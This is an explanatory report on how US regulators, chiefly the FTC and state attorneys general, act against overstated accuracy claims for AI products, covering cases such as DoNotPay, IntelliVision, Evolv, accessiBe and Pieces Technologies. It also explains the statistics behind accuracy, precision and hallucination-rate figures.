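# Regulatory action against overstated accuracy claims in AI products

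## What an accuracy claim is and who polices it

An accuracy claim is any statement, express or implied, that a seller makes to buyers about how often an artificial intelligence (AI) product is right or how well it performs its task. Some claims give a figure, such as "98 percent accurate". Others use a term such as "hallucination-free" (a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or that its source does not support) or compare the product with a human expert. Regulators mostly police these claims with general laws on misleading advertising, which are decades older than the products. In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition.

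DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", told consumers that its service would "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time". Although this claim contains no percentage, a buyer would take it to mean that the documents hold up in court and that nobody needs to pay a lawyer to check them. Most buyers lacked the legal knowledge to find out otherwise until something went wrong. The FTC (2024) brought a case against DoNotPay, alleging that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's output matched the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained any attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service, and to stop claiming that it could replace a professional service unless it had evidence.

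### Three kinds of claim

The dispute with DoNotPay was about the quality of its product. Much of what lawyers call AI washing (false or exaggerated statements that a product uses AI, or about what its AI can do) concerns something else, such as whether the product uses AI at all or how much money it will earn the buyer. This report covers only claims about accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because each kind of falsehood requires different proof.

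The "Active Listening" case is an example of a false claim about the technology itself. Cox Media Group, an American media company, and two smaller firms sold a service that they said was AI-powered and would target local advertisements using conversations picked up by consumers' smart devices. According to DiResta, in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone or use voice data, and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. If so, there was no listening system whose error rate could be measured.

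Testing an accuracy claim means running the product on cases where the right answer is known and counting how often it is right. For an earnings claim, the test is how much buyers earned. Click Profit promised thousands of dollars a month in passive income from "an automated, AI-powered system" for running online shops. The law firm Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) reports that a fifth of the customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned under $2,500. Those customers would have lost out even if the software had worked exactly as designed, which it might have.

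Some cases fall into more than one category. Growth Cave, which sold help with setting up online courses, told buyers that its "AI software" would "automate nearly 100% of the process". The FTC alleged that users had to upload their advertisements, set their appointments and type in their messages by hand. This business opportunity case therefore also involves a performance figure. The proposed orders mix the categories too. DLA Piper points out in *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) that one clause appears to bar both false statements that a product uses AI and misleading statements that AI will improve its "profitability, effectiveness, or efficiency".

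Counts of enforcement actions distinguish even less between the three kinds. DLA Piper counts three FTC cases over AI-related marketing claims filed since April 2025, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. Only the case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, is mainly about accuracy. Benesch lists Workado among companies that made baseless claims about passive income, although the same article later correctly describes the dispute as being about an accuracy figure. Holland & Knight (2025), also a law firm, is more careful and lists exaggerated performance claims separately from products falsely labelled as AI.

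Operation AI Comply, the enforcement sweep that the FTC launched in September 2024, has the same mixture. It comprised five cases, one of which the agency had filed that June. Three of them (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine) concerned online shops that would supposedly earn their buyers a large income. The fourth was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce unlimited consumer reviews from very little input. The FTC objected to the false reviews that subscribers could publish, not to anything Rytr had said about the quality of its tool. Only the fifth case, against DoNotPay, concerned how well an AI product did its job. The total number of "AI cases" is therefore a poor guide to how often regulators test accuracy claims.

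### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the legal basis for all of these cases. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for what counts as deceptive in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2016) restated the test in almost the same terms.

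The seller's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC does not need to show that the claim deceived anyone, so in an AI case it can act on the advertisement without first finding a customer who relied on a wrong answer.

The FTC then looks at the claim from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aimed the advertisement at a particular group, the FTC takes the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. For example, the FTC said it would judge a drug advertisement directed at doctors in light of what doctors know. By the same reasoning, a statistic about a diagnostic tool could be fair in a brochure for radiologists but misleading in an app store. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false reading.

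Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. Accuracy claims usually meet this test. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose or efficacy. Accuracy is a central characteristic of a tool meant to give correct answers. The agency also does not have to prove a loss separately, since it regards injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept".

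The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is vague or obviously exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. It is also reluctant to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. Many AI products do not fit that description. Someone who uses an AI tool to check a contract or read a DNA sample may never learn that the answer was wrong, so the market does less to discourage false claims.

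### The duty to hold evidence first

An accuracy claim can break the law even if nobody shows it to be false. In its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, the FTC warned that an advertising claim made without a "reasonable basis" would violate Section 5 "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", according to the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*. In a policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

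A company can break the law by making an accuracy claim that turns out to be true. The FTC reasons that a seller who makes an objective claim, such as that a detector is right 95 times in 100, also implies having good grounds for it. Consumers would rely less on the claim if they knew the seller had no such grounds, so a company that has run no tests misleads its buyers as soon as the advertisement appears. The company is still in violation if it commissions a study after the FTC starts asking questions and the study finds 96 percent accuracy.

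The FTC may consider evidence produced after a claim was made when it decides whether to bring a case, and it has said that a complaint is often inappropriate if that evidence proves the claim true. It may also use later evidence to interpret tests the firm already had, or to write a narrower order. But it will not accept entirely new tests in place of missing ones, or delay action while the firm produces them. These rules apply only when the charge is lack of substantiation. If the FTC alleges that a claim is false, the date of the evidence is irrelevant.

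How much evidence a firm needs depends first on what it told the public. A company that advertises with "tests prove" must have at least the tests it refers to. If the advertisement doesn't suggest a level of support, the FTC weighs the type of claim and of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The seller of an AI tool that reads medical scans should therefore expect to need much stronger evidence for an accuracy figure than the seller of a film recommender, because a false figure could do far more harm than wasting a user's evening.

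Because of this duty, the FTC begins an investigation by sending the company a nonpublic request for its substantiation, either in an informal access letter or, if necessary, in a formal civil investigative demand. The legal question is what evidence the company had when it advertised, so its own files can settle much of the case before anyone outside has run the product.

Advertisers have complained about this duty since the beginning, and the subtitle of the *Pfizer* note calls the test "a headache for advertisers". Compliance may be harder than usual for AI companies. The consultancy Vega Economics (2023) observes that developers update their systems constantly and that claims can quickly go out of date. A test of last year's model may therefore be weak support for a claim about this year's. But having no such duty seems worse, because a public agency would have to build its own test for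 every product it doubted, while the company that chose the number and has the system could publish first and wait to see whether anyone checked.

### The other enforcers

State attorneys general can also act, because every state has consumer protection laws that cover advertising, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They sometimes sue together with the FTC, as California did in 2023 against CRI Genetics, a DNA-testing firm. The FTC alleged that the firm misled customers about how accurate its reports were, including by claiming that an AI algorithm did the genetic matching. Utah and Nevada joined an FTC suit against a contact lens retailer in October 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 13, 2026).

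A business harmed by a rival's false advertising can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. The business generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can act because the advertiser lacks evidence for it. Securities regulators, chiefly the Securities and Exchange Commission, act when a company's statements about its AI mislead investors.

The advertising industry also polices itself. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, mostly hears companies' challenges to each other's advertisements. It issues recommendations and cannot award money. In the speech *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023), the FTC's consumer protection director called the division a "key partner", but the FTC does not consider itself bound by the division's decisions.

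In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, and each country's authorities and courts apply it through national law.

### From the 2023 warnings to late 2026

FTC action on AI claims has continued under two administrations with very different views of AI regulation. The main steps were these:

- February 2023: FTC advertising staff publish a warning that AI tools must "work as advertised", as the law firm Cooley reports. The staff ask sellers whether they are exaggerating what a product can do, and whether it uses AI at all.
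- August 2023: The FTC sues Automators, a seller of online shops, alleging over $22 million in harm. Mintz (2023), a law firm, notes that some of the disputed claims concern how well the AI tools work.
- September 2024: The FTC launches Operation AI Comply. Its chair, Lina Khan, declares that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The commissioners are unanimous in every case except the one against Rytr, which passes by three votes to two.
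- January to July 2025: President Trump orders agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The administration's AI Action Plan then directs the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation".
- August 2025: The FTC sues Air AI, mainly over earnings claims, and makes final its order against Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98 percent accurate.
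- December 2025: The FTC sets aside the Rytr order. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case, is now chairman. DiResta describes the resulting policy as a "dual approach": the agency no longer treats a tool as unlawful because someone might misuse it, but still pursues companies that misstate what their tools can do.
- January 2026: The FTC announces the resolution of its case against Growth Cave.
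- July 2026: The FTC proposes a policy statement on companies that steer AI outputs away from accuracy.
- August 2026: The FTC (2026) finalizes its orders against Cox Media Group and the two other "Active Listening" firms, which must pay $930,000 in total.
- October 2026: The FTC's early-October actions in the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* concern car, contact lens and health care prices and the sale of martial arts franchises. None of them is about AI.

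## How regulators decide what an advertisement promised

Before the FTC can judge a company's evidence, it has to work out what the company claimed. This is simple when the seller advertises a figure. Many AI companies use a slogan, a product name or a comparison instead, and the agency has to decide what a reasonable buyer would understand it to mean. Four cases from 2024 and 2025 show how it does this. DoNotPay sold its "robot lawyer" to consumers, IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and other large customers, Evolv sold security scanners to schools and other venues, and accessiBe sold a plug-in that it said would make websites usable by people with disabilities. All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC had read their advertising correctly.

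### Reading the whole advertisement

An express claim states its point directly. To find implied claims, the FTC judges the overall impression in context, including how the seller combines phrases and images and the type of transaction. Under its 1983 deception statement, the FTC considers the entire advertisement, transaction or course of dealing, so a sales presentation can count as much as a website.

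An advertisement can make a false claim even if none of its sentences is false. If a company advertises a contract-checking tool with a photograph of a courtroom, the line "lawyers love it" and the slogan "never worry about the small print again", many readers would conclude that the tool catches every risky clause.

The FTC expects any qualification of an advertising claim to be prominent and unambiguous, so true information in the wrong place doesn't correct a false impression. In its complaint in *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, for example, the FTC alleged that accessiBe's plug-in did not fix PDF files, audio or video unless customers bought extra services. According to the complaint, the company mentioned such limits, if at all, in its terms of service, in blog posts or on minor pages of its website, while its main advertisements promised compliance for any website.

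An advertisement's intended audience affects how regulators read it, and for AI products that audience is often another business. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), seven of the FTC's last eight AI-washing cases concerned marketing to businesses. The agency can protect business buyers much as it protects individuals. Even specialist knowledge doesn't help a buyer much if the seller's figures are wrong.

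The claim must also matter to the purchase. The FTC presumes that express claims do because, as the trade magazine F&I and Showroom explains, a company would be unlikely to make one unless it hoped to influence buyers. The legal text *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* says the presumption also covers implied claims that the seller intended and claims that significantly involve health or safety. A company can try to rebut the presumption, but Evolv would have struggled to do so because schools buy weapons scanners to find weapons.

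### Where puffery ends

A useful test for telling puffery from a factual claim is whether an experiment could prove the sentence wrong. The table applies this test to eight sentences. Four come from FTC cases, and the agency has not ruled on the other four, so their placement is a matter of judgment.

| Sentence | Where it falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Our smartest model yet" | Puffery | "Smart" has no agreed measure, and buyers expect a company to praise its new product. Next to a chart of test scores, the same words would imply that the model beats its predecessors on those tests. |
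| "AI you can rely on" | Depends on context | On a general chatbot this is loose praise. On a tool that calculates drug doses, a nurse could reasonably take it to mean that the doses are correct. |
| "The world's first robot lawyer" (DoNotPay) | Implied factual claim | The phrase could pass for a joke, but the company surrounded it with promises of specific legal work. |
| "#1 fully automated ADA and WCAG compliance solution" (accessiBe) | Part puffery, part fact | "#1" is close to a boast. "Compliance" refers to published standards that a website either meets or fails. |
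| "One of the highest accuracy rates on the market" (IntelliVision) | Comparative factual claim | Anyone with test results for the competing products can check it. |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" (IntelliVision) | Absolute factual claim | "Zero" leaves no margin, and at least one ordinary meaning of "bias" is measurable. |
| "As good as a radiologist" | Claim to match a professional | Radiologists' performance is measurable, so the comparison is too. |
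| "98 percent accurate" | Express numerical claim | The buyer receives a number and has no reason to treat it as praise. |

Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) make a similar distinction in *Comments of Free Press*. They oppose the FTC's 2026 proposal to treat accuracy as an implied promise but accept that the agency should act on deceptive claims about "verifiable product performance".

Vague wording frees a seller from the duty to hold evidence only as long as buyers can't reasonably read a testable claim into it. Once they can, the seller may need more evidence than a precise claim would have required, as IntelliVision found with the word "bias".

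### Claims to match a professional

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* relied on the company's slogan and the sales copy around it. None of the advertisements it quoted gave an accuracy rate. DoNotPay promised an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case, warned people against "iffy demand letter templates", and offered its chatbot as an alternative to expensive lawyers. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that called the robot lawyer's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

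The FTC concluded that DoNotPay had claimed its service operated like a human lawyer. It then broke this claim into testable parts of a lawyer's job: applying the law to a client's facts, anticipating problems such as filing deadlines and jurisdiction, and finding legal violations on a client's business website.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's service did not perform as a lawyer would. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could give the chatbot only a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot answered any question or concern after that with a stock message about updating personal details. The customer received a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but the FTC said the service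 could not do this. Besides the lack of testing and attorneys, the agency pointed out that nobody had trained the technology on a comprehensive, current body of American law.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Besides requiring the payment and the notice to customers, the final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* restricts the company's advertising for at least 20 years. DoNotPay may claim that a product performs like a professional only if it already has competent and reliable evidence, meaning tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have produced and objectively evaluated that evidence, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The restriction covers not only law but also fields such as accounting, medicine and translation.

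To meet this standard, a company would probably need lawyers to give the system realistic client problems and compare its work with that of practicing lawyers. Some test clients should leave out an important fact to check whether the system asks for it, as a competent lawyer would. A high bar exam score would be weaker evidence because exam questions supply the facts, so they don't test whether the system asks for them. According to the FTC, DoNotPay's chatbot barely asked for any facts.

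A company can also promise less. It would need far less proof to advertise a product that "drafts a demand letter for you to check" than to advertise a "robot lawyer". In a concurring statement on the case, Ferguson (2024), then a commissioner, doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive protection of lawyers' monopoly against an accurate legal AI, or against a company that honestly advertised a more limited one.

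### Claims to beat a competitor

A company that advertises its product as "more accurate than" another needs to test both on the same cases and score them the same way, because a good result for its own product doesn't show how the other would have done. If it claims that its product is among the best on the market, it needs results for much of that market.

IntelliVision made such a claim in presentations to businesses considering building its software into their products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tests facial recognition algorithms from across the market and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best by false non-match rate, which is how often software fails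 to match two images of the same person. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support the claim.

An algorithm's ranking can depend on the measure used. An algorithm that often fails to recognize the right person may still be good at rejecting other people. A company that leads on one measure should therefore name that measure, since buyers may otherwise assume the company leads overall.

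IntelliVision also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although the NIST results showed that its error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported this charge but declined to define "bias". Some people would call a system biased if its error rates differ between groups, while others would look at the developers' intentions or at how carefully they trained it. Ferguson argued that because IntelliVision had not chosen a meaning, it had to be able to prove the claim under every reasonable one, including equal error rates.

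IntelliVision also claimed it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Under the settlement, the company may not misrepresent the software's accuracy or how well it works for different groups. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the company also needs "competent and reliable testing" before it claims a lack of bias.

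Evolv compared its scanners with metal detectors. It said visitors could walk through without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets", so venues would need fewer staff and have shorter lines. It also insisted that it sold a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector. The digital rights group EFF quotes the FTC's reply that this was "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detected only metallic objects.

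The FTC's main objection was that Evolv's scanners could not detect weapons reliably and keep false alarms low at the same time, as the company had promised. According to Ferguson's (2024) summary of the complaint, the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and higher settings found more weapons but raised the false positive rate to as much as 50 percent. If guards have to search that many harmless visitors, the scanners lose much of their advantage over a metal detector. A fair comparison must therefore use the detection rate and the false alarm rate from the same setting, because a seller could otherwise quote two accurate figures that no customer would get at the same time.

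Evolv had also cited a report on its scanners as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the testing organization to remove negative findings. An advertiser that cites a test makes claims about both the test and the product, and either claim can be false.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) applies the same evidence standard as the DoNotPay order. It covers claims about detection and false alarms, comparisons with metal detectors on speed and labor costs, and any claim Evolv makes through a product name. The order also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, supported the complaint but dissented from this remedy. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC was using allows only orders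 about present or future conduct, and Holyoak thought canceling a contract went further. Ferguson voted for the remedy because no school would get money back, but described it as "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

### Claims of complete success

"Compliant" can be a stricter claim than "98 percent accurate", though it may sound more modest. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The most widely used version has 72 criteria at three levels. To reach the level that most regulators and experts use, a website must satisfy every relevant criterion at that level and the one below, so a single missing image description can make it fail.

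accessiBe said that its AI "allows every business to meet ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours" for $490 a year. (The ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act.) On websites that used the plug-in, the FTC found images of filet mignon and bison with the descriptions "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item". Some visitors who navigated by keyboard got stuck in a search box. Accessibility experts hold that automated tools cannot establish compliance on their own and that people have to test the site by hand. When accessiBe's own staff did so, they found errors on nearly every website they tested. The company therefore held evidence against its claim, which is worse than holding none.

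accessiBe had also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including $1,900 for one on a web design site. These contributed to the overall impression, because readers tend to give a reviewer's praise more weight than a seller's.

The FTC required accessiBe to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant. In a letter to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC explained that the company must also tell customers before they buy that the product covers only certain web domains. A shop's website may send shoppers to another company's domain to pay. Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, took no position on whether the shop must make that page accessible. The two commissioners considered the failures on customers' own websites enough to show deception.

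### Do buyers discount technology marketing?

One objection to this method is that everyone knows technology companies exaggerate. If reasonable buyers already assume that a phrase like "robot lawyer" is an exaggeration, it doesn't mislead them, and the FTC is correcting a misunderstanding they don't have.

The law already accepts the argument that buyers discount puffery. The argument is weaker for specific claims, because buyers need to know roughly what the truth is to discount a claim correctly. Most people have owned enough phones to know how much to discount "all-day battery". A school official buying a weapons scanner for the first time has no such experience, and may not know whether to expect it to miss one knife in a hundred or one in three. Ferguson made a related point in the DoNotPay statement, where he accused some businesses of trying to "exploit media hype and consumer unfamiliarity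 with this new technology". News of real advances in AI can also make a false claim sound more plausible, so some buyers may not discount it at all.

The objection is stronger for business buyers, who can often try a product before they commit. The Evolv order seems to allow for this. Schools could not cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, or if they had bought and installed more scanners after using the first ones for over 45 days. Those schools had presumably seen how well the scanners worked. But a trial helps only if the buyer can notice the errors. A sighted shop owner who installed accessiBe's plug-in would not notice that a blind customer's screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button.

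The companies' behavior suggests that they expected their claims to persuade customers. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop calling its service the world's first robot lawyer, but it was still doing so in 2023. The company would have had less reason to keep the slogan if it thought nobody believed it, although a slogan can also sell a product just by being memorable.

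The FTC still relies heavily on its own reading of an advertisement. In its complaints against DoNotPay and IntelliVision, it cited no survey of what buyers had understood. A company that fought in court could commission one, and would probably have its best chance of winning if its slogan appeared without detailed promises like those DoNotPay put around its own.

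## What evidence an accuracy figure needs

Once a regulator has decided what an advertisement promised, the company has to produce tests that support the promise. If the claim is a figure, the dispute is mostly about what the company counted as an error, how many cases it checked and whether those cases resemble its customers' cases. The FTC's standard of competent and reliable evidence leaves the method to experts in the field, so these questions are more statistical than legal.

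### High accuracy, low precision

Suppose a university runs a detector of AI-written text on 10,000 essays. Students wrote 9,900 of them and a chatbot wrote the other 100. The detector correctly flags 90 of the chatbot's essays (true positives) and misses 10 (false negatives). It also flags 198 essays that students wrote themselves (false positives) and correctly clears the remaining 9,702 (true negatives). These four counts give four different measures of how good the detector is:

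| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the detector is right | (true positives + true negatives) / all cases | 9,792 / 10,000 = 97.9% |
| Recall: the share of AI-written essays it catches | true positives / (true positives + false negatives) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate: the share of students' own essays it flags | false positives / (false positives + true negatives) | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
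| Precision: the share of flagged essays that are AI-written | true positives / (true positives + false positives) | 90 / 288 = 31% |

The seller could truthfully call this detector "98 percent accurate", even though students wrote more than two-thirds of the essays it flags. A dean who saw only the accuracy figure might wrongly assume that a flagged essay is almost certainly the work of a chatbot. Students' essays outnumber AI-written ones 99 to one, so the 2 percent of students' essays that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90 percent of AI-written essays that are correctly flagged. A program that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99 percent.

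If the chatbot had written half of the 10,000 essays, the same detector would catch 4,500 of them and wrongly flag 100 others. Its precision would rise to 98 percent, while its accuracy would fall to 94 percent. Recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same, as long as the essays themselves were similar. A seller who publishes those two figures therefore lets each buyer work out the precision to expect, using the share of cases that are of the kind the detector looks for:

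precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Both figures have to come from the same setting of the product, which was the difficulty with Evolv's weapons scanners.

### Pieces Technologies and very rare errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI tool that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same number. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company, whose tool was in use at at least four major Texas hospitals. According to the announcement, the state's investigators found that these metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The announcement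 didn't include an error rate from the state, so it doesn't show how far off the investigators thought the company's figures were.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety. It also pointed out that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, and Pieces had spent several years building its own.

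Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, and paid no fine. It must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it uses in marketing. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the agreement, and submit to monitoring. The terms last five years, but Pieces can ask to end them after one.

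A hospital can't judge "less than 1 per 100,000" without the information that the company has a duty to disclose. It needs to know what makes a hallucination severe, whether the company counts errors before or after a person has corrected them, and how the company looks for errors. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random and has a second AI flag any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries.

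This procedure saves a lot of work, but a physician who sees only flagged summaries can't find the errors that the second AI missed. The count therefore depends on that AI's recall. The true rate of severe hallucinations is 1.25 times the measured rate if the AI catches 80 percent of them, and five times the measured rate if it catches 20 percent. To measure its recall, physicians would also have to read a random sample of the summaries it had passed. The spokesperson's description, as reported, does not include that step.

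Even with perfect reviewers, a company needs a very large sample to support such a low rate. Suppose they check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently of each other, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention of 95 percent confidence, the company can rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is therefore the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the solution is approximately:

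*p* = 3 / *n*

If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A company that had checked only 10,000 and found none could claim only that fewer than 3 in 10,000 contained a severe error, which is 30 times the limit Pieces advertised. If the reviewers found one severe error, the company would need about 474,000 summaries to support the 1 in 100,000 limit.

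Pieces had recently announced that its product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough for a sample of 300,000, or about one in 18. But if a physician needed two minutes to check each summary against the patient's records, reviewing the sample would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Paxton's announcement does not include the number of summaries the company reviewed.

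More ordinary claims need far fewer test cases, though still more than a quick demonstration provides. A product that gets 196 of 200 cases right scores 98 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 95 to 99.5 percent. The seller could defend "98 percent in a test of 200 cases" more easily than "98 percent accurate", especially if a competitor claims 96 percent.

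### What counts as a hallucination

A large sample doesn't help if the company defines errors more narrowly than its buyers do. The best-documented example comes from legal research. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its competitor Thomson Reuters told lawyers that its product avoided hallucinations. Both products used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software finds relevant documents in a database and gives them to a language model along with the user's question.

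Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products fail. They graded the answers by hand, and another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with those grades on 85 percent of a sample of 48 answers.

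The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted a response as incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citing sources for its key points. By these definitions, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's product on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, Westlaw's product about 42 percent and Ask Practical Law AI about 20 percent. Magesh and colleagues (2025) reported the same range of hallucination rates in the peer-reviewed version, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*.

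Many of the errors would have been hard to notice. Westlaw's product several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided, with a citation to the real case. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" if the term means only that the cited case exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be hallucination-free.

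Most lawyers would probably expect more from the phrase, since they look up cases to support an argument. Under the FTC's approach to implied claims, a seller needs evidence for each meaning reasonable buyers could take from its words. LexisNexis later described its promise more narrowly as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", which still doesn't tell buyers what counts as a hallucination.

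Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate, which is quite possible, because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions. The researchers acknowledged that their rates were not estimates of how often the products fail in everyday use. This is a serious limitation for anyone quoting "17 percent" as the error rate of Lexis+ AI. It matters much less to whether the products had eliminated hallucinations, since even a few clear errors disprove an absolute claim.

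The study is now mainly of historical interest because both companies have since released new products, but the same kind of error still occurs. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared using CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

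### Later tests, and who agrees to them

More recent tests of legal AI have given better results, but for different products. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing which product had produced them. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. The overall scores, which also covered citations and presentation, were 74 to 78 percent for the AI products and 69 percent for lawyers working without generative AI.

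The accuracy figures for legal AI of 65 percent in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025 can't be compared to measure improvement. The tests used different questions, and Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if its sources supported it, whereas Vals AI graded citations separately.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the products lawyers use most were also missing. Vals AI tests products only with the seller's approval and lets sellers withdraw before publication. At least one major company took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Companies with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may make the market look better than it is. The arrangement has a practical justification, since independent testers often can't get access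 without the seller's help. Thomson Reuters refused Magesh and colleagues access to Westlaw's AI product three times and granted it only after they published their first results.

### Errors per what?

Every error rate is a fraction, and a seller can make it smaller by choosing a larger denominator. In the 2024 legal study, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI appeared equally prone to hallucination because the researchers divided by all the questions asked. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, compared with 18 percent for Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers, about one in five from Lexis+ AI and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI contained a hallucination.

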